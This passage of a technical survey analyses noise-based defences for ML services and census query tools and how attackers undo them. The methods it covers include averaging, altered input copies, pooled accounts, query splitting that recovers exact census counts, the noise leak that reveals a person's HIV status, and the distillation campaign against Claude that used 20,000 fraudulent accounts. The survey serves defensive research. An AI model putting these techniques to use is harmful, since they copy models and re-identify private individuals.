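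Chen, Zhu and colleagues compare QUEEN with ModelGuard-W but not with ModelGuard-S, because they say ModelGuard-W is better in most cases. QUEEN's Caltech256 result is lower than the 75.2% that Tang and colleagues report for ModelGuard-S, but the two papers used different target models, and ModelGuard-S doesn't reduce the service's accuracy. Chen, Zhu and colleagues also cite the entropy bound in support of QUEEN. The bound applies to every mechanism, including one that returns the true scores, so it supports a particular defence only when combined with an estimate of the remaining entropy.

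Another approach is to make copies identifiable rather than prevent them. *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) adds a watermark, a hidden pattern of behaviour that a copy learns from the service's answers. The service compares each query with a secret set of marked images. The more similar they are, the more it shifts the scores towards a chosen class, and it sometimes changes the label as well. The owner can later send marked images to a suspected copy and check whether it favours that class.

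Recovering the scores weakened the watermark but did not remove it. On CUB200, the partial Bayes attack raised the surrogate's accuracy from 42.6% to 54.5% and reduced the share of marked images that triggered the watermark from 52.8% to 25.6%. On Caltech256, accuracy rose from 74.8% to 80.2%, and the share fell from 59.6% to 22.2%.

A success rate of 25.6% is still enough to identify a copy. Proving ownership with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would take about 1,180 queries to the suspected copy by Xu and colleagues' formula, though their table lists 590. The owner must still find the copy and be able to query it, so a watermark offers no protection against an attacker who keeps the copy private.

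## Noise that is fixed for each input

Averaging repeated answers does not remove fixed noise, because the service draws it only once per input. If the first answer in the running example is (0.82, 0.14, 0.05), the hundredth is the same, so 100 queries give the attacker no more information than one.

The service can store each answer and look it up when the same input comes back, which takes more memory as queries accumulate. Or it can seed its random-number generator with a value calculated from the input, which reproduces the noise without storing anything.

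When the noise was seeded by the input in the CIFAR-100 attack by Wang and colleagues, the surrogate reached 50.3% accuracy after 16 repeats, no better than with one query. This is expected, because 16 identical answers contain no more information than one. The test didn't include an attacker who varies the input.

### Why the seed needs a secret key

An adaptive attacker knows how the service calculates the seed. If the seed depends only on the input, the attacker can reproduce the noise and subtract it. In the running example, the noise (0.5, −0.3, −0.4) led to the answer (0.82, 0.14, 0.05). The attacker can recover the logits (2, 1, 0) from that single answer, up to the usual constant and rounding. An unkeyed seed is therefore worse than fresh noise, which forces the attacker to repeat the query.

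The remedy is to seed the noise generator with a cryptographic hash of a secret key and the input. Without the key, the attacker can't predict the noise.

The service should use the same key for every account. If the seed also depended on the account, an attacker with 16 accounts could collect 16 independent answers to one input. Changing the key also gives the attacker a new draw for every input, and averaging over R keys reduces the error variance to σ²/R. If the service stores answers and lets them expire, the attacker can likewise get a new draw after each expiry.

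MemGuard, Jia and colleagues' defence against membership inference, uses an unkeyed seed but leaks less, because the randomness only selects between two answers. For each input, the service computes a perturbation and adds it to the true scores with probability p. Otherwise it returns the true scores. When the perturbation helps confuse the attack, p is ε/d, capped at 1, where ε is the maximum expected distortion allowed and d is the distance between the true and perturbed scores.

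Suppose the true scores are (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), the perturbed scores are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ε is 0.1. The distance d is 0.33, so p is about 0.30. If the service made a new random choice each time, an attacker who sent the input 50 times would see one vector about 15 times and the other about 35 times. The attacker could calculate d from the two vectors, work out that p is about 0.30, and conclude that the rarer vector is the perturbed one.

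Jia and colleagues prevent this with "one-time randomness". The service quantises each feature of the input, hashes the result, and uses the hash as the seed for a number p′ between 0 and 1. It adds the perturbation only if p′ is less than p. They accept that an attacker can calculate p′, but argue that someone who has seen only one of the two vectors doesn't know p and so can't tell which one it is.

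An attacker can still exploit this rule because calculating p′ takes no queries. The attacker can calculate it offline for slightly altered copies of an input until one has p′ above 0.98, which takes about 50 copies on average. The service perturbs that copy's scores only if p is also above 0.98, which requires d to be below about 0.102. A single query therefore returns scores for the copy that are either exact or within 0.102 of the truth, compared with a perturbation of 0.33 in the example. A secret key would prevent the attacker from choosing copies this way.

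### Averaging over slightly altered copies

Even with a secret key, a small change to the input gives a completely different seed. An attacker can send M slightly altered copies, x + δ₁ to x + δ_M, and get independent noise on each. Let b be the average difference between the true logits of the copies and the true logit of x. The expected squared error of the averaged answer is then

σ²/M + b²

If the logit changes by at most L per unit of distance and every copy lies within distance h of x, then b is at most Lh. Sending more copies reduces only the first term. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for σ = 1.

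| Copies (M) | b = 0 | b = 0.05 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The two terms are equal at M = σ²/b², and extra copies beyond that point bring little improvement. For b = 0.3, that point is about 11 copies.

The attacker can reduce b by choosing the copies in pairs, x + δ and x − δ. If the logit rises in one direction, it falls by nearly the same amount in the other, so the two changes nearly cancel, leaving an error of order h² from the curvature. For a linear model they cancel exactly, however large δ is.

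If the service seeds the noise with the exact input, the attacker can also make h tiny. A CIFAR-100 image has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing one value by 1 gives up to 6,144 copies that look identical to a person and usually have almost the same true scores, but each has its own noise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can average out the noise by paraphrasing or slightly altering inputs, but they describe near-duplicates as "strictly more expensive" than repeats. For images the difference is negligible, because a script can make the copies and the service charges the same for each query. It may be larger for text, where changing a word can change the scores.

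Quantising the input before hashing, as MemGuard does, prevents many small changes from altering the seed. But it works less well when the input has many features. Suppose the service groups pixel values into blocks of 16 levels. About one value in eight is then at the edge of its block, which is nearly 400 values in a CIFAR-100 image. Moving any one of these a single level into the next block changes the seed. Quantisation does nothing for binary features, such as the 446 in the Location dataset on which Jia and colleagues tested MemGuard. An attacker can flip any one of them to get a new seed, although a flip may change the true scores more than a one-level change to a pixel would.

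### The smoothing attack

Attackers can also use the larger alterations common in training image classifiers, such as crops and flips. In the smoothing attack, the attacker queries several altered versions of each image, averages the outputs, and trains the surrogate on the averages. Xu and colleagues credit the attack to *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which compares watermarking methods for image classifiers and attacks that remove the watermarks.

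Xu and colleagues tested the attack on DAWN, a watermark that changes the labels of some queries and records them. The owner later checks whether a suspected copy has learned the changed labels. On CIFAR-10, smoothing reduced the watermark's success rate from 49.1% to 6.5%, and the surrogate's accuracy only from 85.4% to 85.1%. This is probably because DAWN selects individual images, so most altered versions of an image keep their correct labels and outweigh the changed one.

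The same attack did not weaken Xu and colleagues' own watermark, which had a success rate of 65.0% without smoothing and 68.8% with it. That watermark shifts the scores more for images that resemble its marked images. Altered versions of an image resemble the marked images about equally, so averaging their scores preserves the shift.

These figures measure more than how well smoothing removes noise. The attack also reduced the success rate of EWE, a watermark that the owner trains into the model, from 39.9% to 2.1%. EWE adds no noise to the answers, so smoothing must also remove other patterns that crops and flips disturb.

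A defender can apply the same principle to noise by making it vary gradually with the input. Correlated noise limits how far the expected squared error can fall, as it does for repeated answers. With altered copies, the minimum error rises to rσ² + b², where r is the correlation between the noise on any two copies.

As copies get further from the original, their noise becomes more independent (r falls), but their true scores differ more (b rises). With σ = 1, r = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the typical error never falls below about 0.44, however many copies the attacker sends. The drawback of gradual noise is that it is nearly constant in a small area, so an attacker who learns the true scores of one input can correct the answers for its neighbours.

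### Recovering exact census counts

Official statistics provide a clear example of how reused noise can fail. The Australian Bureau of Statistics lets people query census data through an online tool called TableBuilder, which returns counts such as the number of men in their thirties in a given suburb. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (Asghar and Kaafar, 2019) studies the method behind TableBuilder.

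In their model of the method, the service adds a random whole number between −r and r to each count and replaces small counts with zero. To prevent the noise from being averaged out, it uses the same noise whenever two queries match exactly the same people. It selects the noise by giving each person a key and combining the keys of everyone who matches. If the people aged 20–29 in a dataset are exactly those who live in Redfern, asking for either count gives the same noisy answer. This is much stronger than recognising a repeated query, because rewording the query doesn't change the noise.

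The attack uses pairs of queries that match different people but whose true answers add up to the same total. Suppose the attacker wants the total number of people in four suburbs, D, N, R and S. They can ask for D alone and for N, R and S together, then add the two answers. Or they can ask for D and N together, and for R and S together. Every split has the same true total, but each group contains different people and so gets its own noise. There are seven ways to split four suburbs into two groups, and 2^(m−1) − 1 ways to split m suburbs, which is 2,047 for 12 suburbs.

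Each noise term has variance r(r + 1)/3, so after averaging the totals from k splits the error variance is

2r(r + 1) / (3k)

For r = 2 and k = 200, the standard error is 0.14. The true total is a whole number, so the attacker recovers it exactly by rounding the average, unless the error reaches 0.5, which happens about four times in 10,000. The splits add no error of their own, unlike altered copies of an image.

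The attacker can find the count for one more suburb by repeating the procedure with that suburb included and subtracting the first total from the second. This works even if the service replaces that suburb's count with zero, because it does not suppress the counts for the larger groups. The attack can therefore reveal that exactly one person has a certain combination of characteristics, which makes that person easier to identify.

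Keeping r secret doesn't help much. The attacker asks for the number of men in some group, the number of women, and the total, then subtracts the total from the sum of the first two. The true counts cancel and leave a combination of three noise terms, which always lies between −3r and 3r. After repeating this for many groups, the attacker takes the largest absolute value, divides it by 3 and rounds up. If r is 5, a value of 13, 14 or 15 gives the right answer. Of the (2r + 1)³ equally likely combinations of noise, 20 are extreme enough, so the probability of success with m groups is

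1 − (1 − 20/(2r + 1)³)^m

For r = 5 and m = 200, this is just over 95%. Asghar and Kaafar count this as 200 queries, because TableBuilder can return all three counts in one table.

For ethical reasons, they tested the noise-removal attack on other data, using an interface that mimicked TableBuilder. The first test used a synthetic dataset of 600,000 people and an attribute with 107 possible values, with r = 2. With 400 queries per value, the attack recovered all 107 counts exactly, including six that the service had suppressed, and identified 56 true zeros. With 100 queries per value, it recovered 104 counts.

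The second test recovered the number of people of each age in an extract from the 1994 US census. The table shows the average share of 111 counts that were exactly right.

| Noise range | 100 queries per age | 200 queries | 400 queries | 500 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | 93.0% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
| ±3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| ±5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

A wider range delays the attack but doesn't stop it. Asghar and Kaafar show that to prevent the attack, the noise has to grow at least in proportion to the square root of the number of queries, so no fixed range is enough. When they reported the problem, the Bureau told them it planned to limit queries per user, monitor usage and give unregistered guests only highly aggregated data.

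### Noise that reveals who is in the group

Diffix, a commercial system for querying personal data, uses a more elaborate form of reused noise, which *Diffix-Birch* (2018) calls "sticky layered noise". Each condition in a query, such as "age = 34", adds a static and a dynamic noise term. The static term's seed depends on the condition, so the term is the same in every query that contains that condition. The dynamic term's seed also depends on which people match the whole query.

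According to Asghar and Kaafar, these layers of noise would resist their attack on TableBuilder. If every query in the attack includes the condition "occupation = nurse", the static noise for that condition is the same each time and doesn't average out. The drawback is that every answer is noisier.

But the dynamic noise creates a different leak. *When the Signal is in the Noise* (Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues, 2018) considers an attacker who knows several facts about Bob, a person in the database, and wants to learn a secret one, such as whether he has HIV. The known facts must single Bob out.

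Suppose the attacker knows five facts about Bob. The first query counts the people who match him on four of them and don't have HIV. The second query counts the people in that group who differ from Bob on the fifth fact. Only Bob could be in the first group but not the second.

If Bob has HIV, he is in neither group. The two queries then match the same people, so the noise they share cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. Only the two noise terms for the extra condition remain, with a total variance of 2. If Bob doesn't have HIV, the groups differ by one person, which changes the dynamic noise for all five shared conditions. The difference between the answers has an average of 1 and a variance of 12. The change in the noise is much easier to detect than the difference of one in the count.

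The attacker rewrites the queries in logically equivalent ways to get more independent samples, then uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide between the two cases. On a synthetic dataset designed to suit the attack, Gadotti and colleagues inferred the secret with 89.4% accuracy from five known facts.

Their second attack adds dummy conditions to the queries to get new noise, and checks whether the known facts are suitable. On four real datasets, it could target at least 93% of people and was 93.3% to 97.1% accurate, using a median of 304 queries per person. An optimised version needed at most 32 queries per person and was 91.7% accurate, but could target only 55.4% of people.

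Both attacks depend on a flexible query language, and a classifier's interface usually has no equivalent of "the same query, but without Bob". But any service that seeds its noise from something it wants to hide is open to a similar leak. If a classifier seeded its noise from the rounded true scores, for example, a sudden change in the noise between two similar inputs would show that a score had crossed a rounding boundary.

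### Giving a whole region the same answer

A defender can try to detect and refuse related queries. But Asghar and Kaafar point out that an attacker can hide the queries among innocent ones or split the groups into three instead of two, and that detecting such attacks in general can be computationally infeasible.

A defence can instead return the same answer, not just the same noise, for a whole region of inputs, as ModelGuard-S does by quantising the scores. Small changes to the input then usually return the same answer, so averaging the answers doesn't help the attacker.

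*Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) applies a similar idea to systems that return decisions. Such a system predicts costs from a user's features and then returns the lowest-cost option that meets certain constraints. For example, it might choose which types of video to recommend. A classifier that returns only the top class is a special case.

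Their defence acts only when the predicted costs are close to a boundary where the best decision changes. It lists the best decision and any neighbouring ones whose boundary lies within an angle ε, picks one at random, and stores the choice. The service returns the stored choice whenever the same list comes up again, for any input, so repeating an input or altering it slightly does not give a new draw. The expected loss in decision quality is at most proportional to ε.

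For a classifier, inputs near the boundary between A and B have the same list on both sides. If the stored choice is B, every input in that strip gets B, which in effect moves the boundary by ε into A's region. An attacker who assumes the answers are correct learns the moved boundary. In tests with a very small ε of 0.0015 radians, three attacks with 3,000 queries each all had a higher median error with the defence than without it, though each setting had only five runs.

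An attacker who knows ε would have a simpler task, because they would only need to work out which way each boundary had moved. Elmachtoub and colleagues leave the study of attackers who model the defence to future work.

### Blending the scores of nearby records

*Neighborhood Blending* (Zafar, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against membership inference that replaces the input's scores with the average of confidence vectors from three to five training records. The service picks these records at random from those with the same predicted class as the input, favouring similar ones. This keeps the top class unchanged.

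The defence worked well in most of the tests. On a random forest trained on the Purchase data with 100 classes, it reduced the accuracy of one membership attack from 97.9% to 51.3%. It was less effective on a neural network for CIFAR-10, where attack accuracy fell from 70.7% to 61.8%.

The algorithm makes a new random selection for each query and doesn't store the result, even though Zafar and colleagues assume an attacker with unlimited queries. Averaging repeated answers would not recover the input's true scores, because the average approaches a weighted blend of other records' scores. Repeated queries could still reveal membership, because an input that is a training record is its own closest neighbour and can appear in the blend, whereas a non-member can't.

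How often this happens depends on the privacy parameter ε that controls the selection. Under the bounds in Zafar and colleagues' proof, the closest record is at most e^(ε/2) times as likely to be chosen first as the most distant one, which is 1.65 times for ε = 1. With 1,000 candidates and five selections, a member's own scores would therefore enter fewer than 1% of the answers, and the attacker would need many repeats to notice. A larger ε makes the blend more faithful to the input but also lets the attacker learn more from repeated queries. Their ε guarantee covers a single selection, so storing and reusing the selection for each input would be a sensible addition.

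### Limits on repeats and colluding accounts

Limits on repeated inputs offer weak protection if the attacker can pool answers from several accounts. With fresh noise and a limit that lets each account send the same input M times, an attacker with A accounts can reduce the error variance to σ²/(AM). If each account may send an input only once, 16 accounts are enough to reproduce the attack that undid the noise on CIFAR-100.

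Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the report on campaigns to copy Claude mentioned earlier, suggests how many accounts a well-funded attacker can control. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed their traffic with unrelated customer requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. The report describes attackers collecting written answers, not averaging noisy scores, so it is evidence only about the number of accounts.

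An attacker with 20,000 accounts could make the 400,000 queries in the CIFAR-100 attack with 20 queries per account, without any account needing to send the same image twice. A limit strict enough to stop this would also stop most ordinary customers. Limits on TableBuilder users have the same problem, because 20 people sharing the work need only 20 queries each to recover a count that takes 400.

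The service can instead count repeats of an input across all accounts. To do that it must recognise repeated inputs, and if it can, it can just as easily return a stored answer. Altered copies of an input get around both measures unless the service recognises them too.

Providers can also look for signs that accounts are linked. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other request data, and detected one campaign while it was still running.

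## Noise against attacks that estimate gradients from scores

An attacker looking for an adversarial example, a slightly altered input that the model misclassifies, mostly needs to know how the scores change when the input changes. Many such attacks compare the scores of two nearby inputs, and noise disrupts that comparison far more than it disrupts the reading of a single score.

### What a small step does to the noise

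Let f(x) be the quantity the attacker wants to lower for an image x, such as the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The attacker queries the model at x and at a second point a distance h away in some direction u, then divides the difference between the two values of f by h. Without noise, this finite difference approximates the slope of f in that direction. The attacker combines slopes in many directions to estimate the gradient, which shows how to change the image to lower f.

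If the service adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to f, the attacker instead calculates

(f(x + hu) + ε₁ − f(x) − ε₂) / h

The difference between the two noise terms has a standard deviation of √2σ, so dividing by h gives √2σ/h. With σ = 0.01 and h = 0.001, the typical error in the slope is about 14. Averaging n answers at each point divides the error by √n, so reducing it to 0.1 takes 20,000 queries at each of the two points, while estimating the score itself to within 0.001 takes only 100 queries.

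Some attacks need only the sign of the change in score. If the true slope is 1, the score moves by 0.001 while the noise in the difference is 0.014, so a single comparison gives the right sign 53% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes about 540 queries at each point.

The attacker can choose a larger step h, which reduces the noise in proportion but increases the error from the curvature of f. This error is about h/2 times the second derivative of f. The table assumes σ = 0.01 and a second derivative of 1.

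| Step h | Noise in the slope | Repeats per point to reduce it to 0.1 | Error from curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 14 | 20,000 | 0.0005 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.014 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this example, increasing the step to 0.1 reduces the number of repeats needed from 20,000 to two. How large a step an attacker can use in practice depends on how sharply the model's scores curve.

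The attacker can also pool directions instead of repeating queries. Suppose they pick J random directions, query two points for each, and repeat every query N times. For small steps and an input with d values, the expected squared error of the estimated gradient is about

(d + 1)‖∇f‖²/J + 2dσ²/(h²JN)

The first term remains even without noise, because J random directions capture only part of the gradient. The second comes from the noise and depends only on the product JN, so with a fixed number of queries the attacker does best with N = 1 and as many directions as possible. Attacks that accept or reject one change at a time can't pool results across directions in this way, so they benefit more from repeating queries.

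### Tests of noisy outputs in 2019 and 2021

Khan, Khan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the model's confidences in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019). Largely the same group extended the work in *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021). Their main test was ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient one pixel at a time. On 100 ImageNet photographs, noise with σ = 0.24 reduced ZOO's success rate from 69% to zero. The success rate of a second attack, which estimates the gradient from random directions, fell from 100% to 73% at σ = 0.01 and to 2% at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.01, the noise had no visible effect on the model's accuracy.

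They then let the attackers average 10, 50 or 100 answers. Averaging defeated the defence when the attacker had the model's parameters (a white-box attacker), because such an attacker calculates gradients directly, without dividing by a step size. It didn't help ZOO, which uses only the model's outputs.

The step size explains much of this. ZOO used h = 0.0001 on pixel values between 0 and 1, comparing points on either side of the image. At σ = 0.01, the noise in each estimated slope has a standard deviation of about 71, and averaging 100 answers reduces it only to about 7. An ordinary 8-bit image can't represent such a small step, since its smallest possible change is 39 times larger. Using that larger step would require about 1,500 times fewer repeats to reach the same noise level.

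Park and colleagues tried larger steps for ZOO on handwritten digits, but these made the attack only slightly more successful against the noise and much less successful against the undefended model. Replacing ZOO's usual solver with a Newton solver worked better. The attack then succeeded without averaging until the noise reached σ = 1, where averaging made it succeed again. If the noise is added to the confidences, σ = 1 would put a wrong class first in most answers from a ten-class model, even when the model is certain. Averaging therefore failed in 2019 partly because of the attack algorithm used.

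Khan and colleagues also argue that averaging can't remove the error even in expectation, because the attack takes logarithms of noisy confidences, which introduces a bias. As in score recovery, averaging the confidences before taking logarithms reduces that bias.

Aithal and Li (2021), in *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, found that even less noise was enough against attacks with default settings. They show that the ratio of signal power to noise power in an estimated slope is at most 2L²h²/σ², where L is the fastest rate at which the scores can change. With L = 1 and the numbers used above, this limit is 0.02. In their ImageNet tests, the attacker had up to a million queries to make the model choose a particular wrong class. Without noise, NES, an attack that uses random directions, succeeded on all the images. It succeeded on 20% at σ = 0.0001 and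 2% at σ = 0.01.

Repeating queries only partly restored the attack's success rate. The table shows this rate for AutoZOOM, a faster variant of ZOO. Random guessing would give about 10%.

| Answers averaged | MNIST, σ = 0.0001 | MNIST, σ = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.0001 | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 15% | 42% | 20% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 46% | 24% |
| 100 | 45% | 18% | 59% | 28% |
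| 1,000 | 48% | 23% | 54% | 30% |

Aithal and Li conclude that the defence is robust to averaging. Their measurements suggest a narrower conclusion, because the changes the attack had to measure were close to zero even before the service added noise. With a step of 0.001, the median change in the CIFAR-10 model's output between the two points was 0.00000003. At σ = 0.0001, averaging 1,000 answers still leaves noise about 150 times that size in the difference.

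They also calculate that when σ is 0.0001 or more, no realistic number of repeats would give even the sign of the slope with 70% reliability. That result depends on an approximate estimator whose bias is larger than the signal. With their typical CIFAR-10 values, averaging the confidences before taking logarithms would require about 5,500 answers at each point. That is far too many for one direction, but a step ten times larger would reduce the number to about 55. They object that larger steps make the gradient estimate worse, but this is true only once the error from curvature exceeds the error from noise.

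Doubling the queries per NES gradient estimate from 50 to 100 didn't help the attack either, and its success rate went from 20% to 16%. The noise was so much larger than the signal that halving its variance made little difference.

An attacker with a surrogate model can calculate gradients on it without dividing by h, and adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. P-RGF, which uses a surrogate's gradients to guide its queries, still succeeded on 36% to 56% of ImageNet images at σ = 0.01, depending on the model, though it only had to cause any misclassification and could make larger changes to the image. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that noise on the outputs does nothing against transferred examples.

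### Noise on the inputs

The service can instead add noise to each input before the model sees it. In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) show that the defense's effectiveness depends on the ratio of the defender's noise, ν, to the attacker's step, μ.

For small changes, noise of size ν on the input moves the score by about ν‖∇f‖, while the attacker's own random step of size μ moves it by about μ‖∇f‖. The noise in the difference between two answers is therefore about √2 ν/μ times the signal. The gradient cancels, so the attacker can reduce this ratio only by taking larger steps, not by working where the model is steeper.

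In Qin and colleagues' analysis, the number of queries grows in proportion to (ν/μ + √2/2)². Compared with no noise, the attack takes about 6 times as many queries when ν equals μ and 860 times as many when ν is 20 times μ. But the formula is an upper bound on the queries needed, so it doesn't rule out a better attack that needs fewer. Their bound on how often noise misleads a search attack is also an upper bound, so it can't guarantee protection either.

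They tested the standard countermeasure, expectation over transformation (EOT), in which the attacker averages over the defence's randomness at every step of the attack. When the noise is added to the input, this average approaches the mean score in a small neighbourhood of x, not the score at x. The table shows success rates with ν = 0.02 and a fixed total of 10,000 queries per image, so an attacker who averages ten answers per point can query only a tenth as many points. Of the attacks in the table, Bandit estimates gradients and reuses information from earlier steps, while SignHunter and Square search by testing changes to the image.

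| Attack | CIFAR-10, 1 answer | CIFAR-10, 10 answers | ImageNet, 1 answer | ImageNet, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52% | 56% | 24% | 22% |
| Bandit | 30% | 46% | 40% | 51% |
| SignHunter | 63% | 81% | 47% | 57% |
| Square | 70% | 88% | 65% | 83% |

Repeating queries helped the two search attacks considerably, even though the repeats counted toward the same query budget. NES gained little on CIFAR-10 and lost slightly on ImageNet, which roughly matches the pooling calculation. When Qin and colleagues gave NES ten times as many queries to allow for the repeats, its success rate rose to 66% on CIFAR-10 and 31% on ImageNet.

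Much of the protection in these tests came from badly chosen steps. NES used a step of 0.001, a twentieth of the defender's noise. With step and noise both at 0.01, it almost never failed on CIFAR-10. Steps that were too large also weakened the attack. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised NES's failure rate from 5% to 23%. In another comparison, with ν = 0.02, the attackers tuned both the step and the number of repeats. NES then succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and about 75% of ImageNet images, and Square succeeded on roughly 90% of each.

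Noise further protected a model that was already robust. Adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples, had limited the Square attack's success rate to 50% on CIFAR-10. Adding noise with ν = 0.05 reduced this to 27%, but also lowered accuracy from 89.5% to 87.4%.

### Tests from 2026

The 2019 and 2021 figures are now mainly of historical interest because newer tests use stronger attacks and compare several defences under the same conditions. Dashtbani and colleagues allowed NES 10,000 queries per image. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 1 on the logits, it succeeded on 87% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99% without a defence, and needed about 1,200 queries instead of 350. On ImageNet it succeeded on 78%.

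They also combined EOT with the Square attack on CIFAR-10. The attacker was allowed 1,000 steps, regardless of how many answers it averaged at each step. Their own defence multiplies the logits by a random factor m.

| Defence | 1 answer per step | 5 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input, ν = 0.01 | 57% | 77% | 83% |
| Noise on the logits, σ = 1 | 57% | 66% | 70% |
| Random factor between 0.5 and 10 | 40% | 50% | 55% |
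| Random factor between 0.5 and 1,000 | 36% | 41% | 43% |

Dashtbani and colleagues concede that enough repeated queries would remove the randomness. Their formula also suggests an attack that needs no repeats, though they don't draw this conclusion. The defense multiplies every logit in an answer by the same random factor, m, so ratios between logit gaps don't change. In the running example, the logits (2, 1, 0) have a gap of 1 between A and B and of 2 between A and C. If m is 3, the gaps become 3 and 6, but their ratio is still one half. An attacker could compare this ratio across nearby inputs without noise and try to reduce it. It reaches zero exactly when B's logit equals A's. The attack requires answers precise enough to show at least three classes, and a very large m can hide the ratio by pushing the smaller confidences down to zero.

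Averaging repeated queries does not weaken a deterministic defence. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes one that changes the confidences so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the true one, while keeping the top class the same. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image, the Square attack succeeded on 31% of images against this defence, compared with 64% for logit noise, 47% for random scaling and 99% with no defence.

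Their explanation is less convincing than their results. In a series of Square attacks on CIFAR-10, the inferred direction averaged 25 to 28 degrees from the true one. A small step 28 degrees off still makes 88% as much progress as one in the true direction, so the angle alone probably doesn't account for such a large drop.

The adaptive tests are also weak. Averaging ten identical answers only uses up the query budget. On an ImageNet model, EOT succeeded on 24% of images, compared with 34% for the ordinary Square attack. A stronger test would use an attacker who has learned to undo the distortion from single answers.

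AAA, an earlier deterministic defence, reshapes the scores so that they rise and fall in waves as an attack progresses, which traps the attacker in false low points. Dashtbani and colleagues countered it by reversing direction whenever the attack stalled, which raised the Square attack's success rate from 46% to 81%.

### An attacker who needs only one success

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a weakness of randomised classifiers that attackers can exploit without estimating gradients. If a randomised classifier labels an input correctly with probability p, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.99, an attacker who submits the same input 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one error, and one error may be enough to get a forbidden image past a filter.

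Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, it became less accurate with each retry, even with 100 copies per vote. A deterministic version, which reused the same noise for every prediction, stayed equally accurate. The deterministic version's advantage holds on average but not for every input, because fixed noise can make it misclassify a particular image every time.

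The argument applies only if the noise can change the predicted class, so retrying doesn't help against random scaling, which leaves that class unchanged. In the running example, where the noise on the logits has σ = 1, A comes first in about 73% of answers, so ten tries on the unaltered input have a 96% chance of producing a different class at least once.

Lucas and colleagues also claim that making a defence deterministic doesn't reduce its robustness to white-box attackers. Two of their three examples support this. The third is DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove both the noise and the attacker's changes. Under attack, the random version classified 88% of images correctly. Accuracy was 67% with one fixed seed, 83% with two alternating seeds, and 88% with three.

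A loss of 21 points doesn't fit the claim that a defense loses nothing by being deterministic. But the 88% may be too high. Three alternating seeds are entirely predictable, and an attacker who knew about them could average over all three. Such a simple pattern still restored the full 88%, which suggests that the attack worked poorly against variation and supports the other half of the paper's title, that randomness hinders evaluators. The figures come from one attack in 2023, so we can't tell from them whether the protection was real or the test was weak. Lucas and colleagues accept that randomness helps against attackers who can only send queries.

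Removing randomness by using the same noise in every answer would also be a mistake for noise added to scores. The noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from another, so the finite difference is exact. Seeding the noise with a secret key and the input avoids this, but near-identical copies of the input then each get their own noise, so the p^N argument applies to them.

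## What a differential-privacy guarantee on outputs protects

Several defences add noise to a model's outputs, and their designers claim that this satisfies differential privacy, which offers a mathematical proof of protection. But designers have used the term for different guarantees, which protect training records, class scores, or the boundary between two classes. An attacker who recovers the true scores may break one of these guarantees without affecting another.

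### The definition and what it leaves open

Let A be a mechanism that takes secret data S and returns a random output. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours S and S′ and every set O of possible outputs,

P(A(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(A(S′) ∈ O) + δ

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any output is at most about 10.5% more likely under S than under S′. A small positive δ allows rare exceptions.

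Suppose an attacker knows that the secret is either S or S′, with equal probability, and guesses after seeing the output. The probability that the guess is right is at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε). *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) uses this bound to compare guarantees. For δ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 52.5% when ε = 0.1 and 73.1% when ε = 1.

The definition of differential privacy doesn't specify which data count as neighbours. If no two different secrets were neighbours, every mechanism would satisfy it with ε = 0, including one that published the secret. Usually, two datasets count as neighbours if they differ in one person's record.

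How much noise a mechanism needs depends on the sensitivity, which is the most the exact answer can change between neighbours. For a single number with sensitivity Δ, Laplace noise with scale Δ/ε gives ε-differential privacy.

Suppose a service trains 1,000 models on separate parts of its data and reports their average confidence in class A, which is 0.665. Changing one record affects only one model, so the average moves by at most 0.001. Adding Laplace noise with scale 0.01 to the average then gives ε = 0.1.

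Adding Gaussian noise to the logits, as the service does in the running example, gives training records no guarantee unless the provider can prove a limit on how far one record could move a logit. Zhu and colleagues note that calculating this limit exactly, known as the sensitivity, is NP-hard in general. For predictions, tight bounds on sensitivity exist only for restricted kinds of model, such as convex ones.

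### Private prediction and private training

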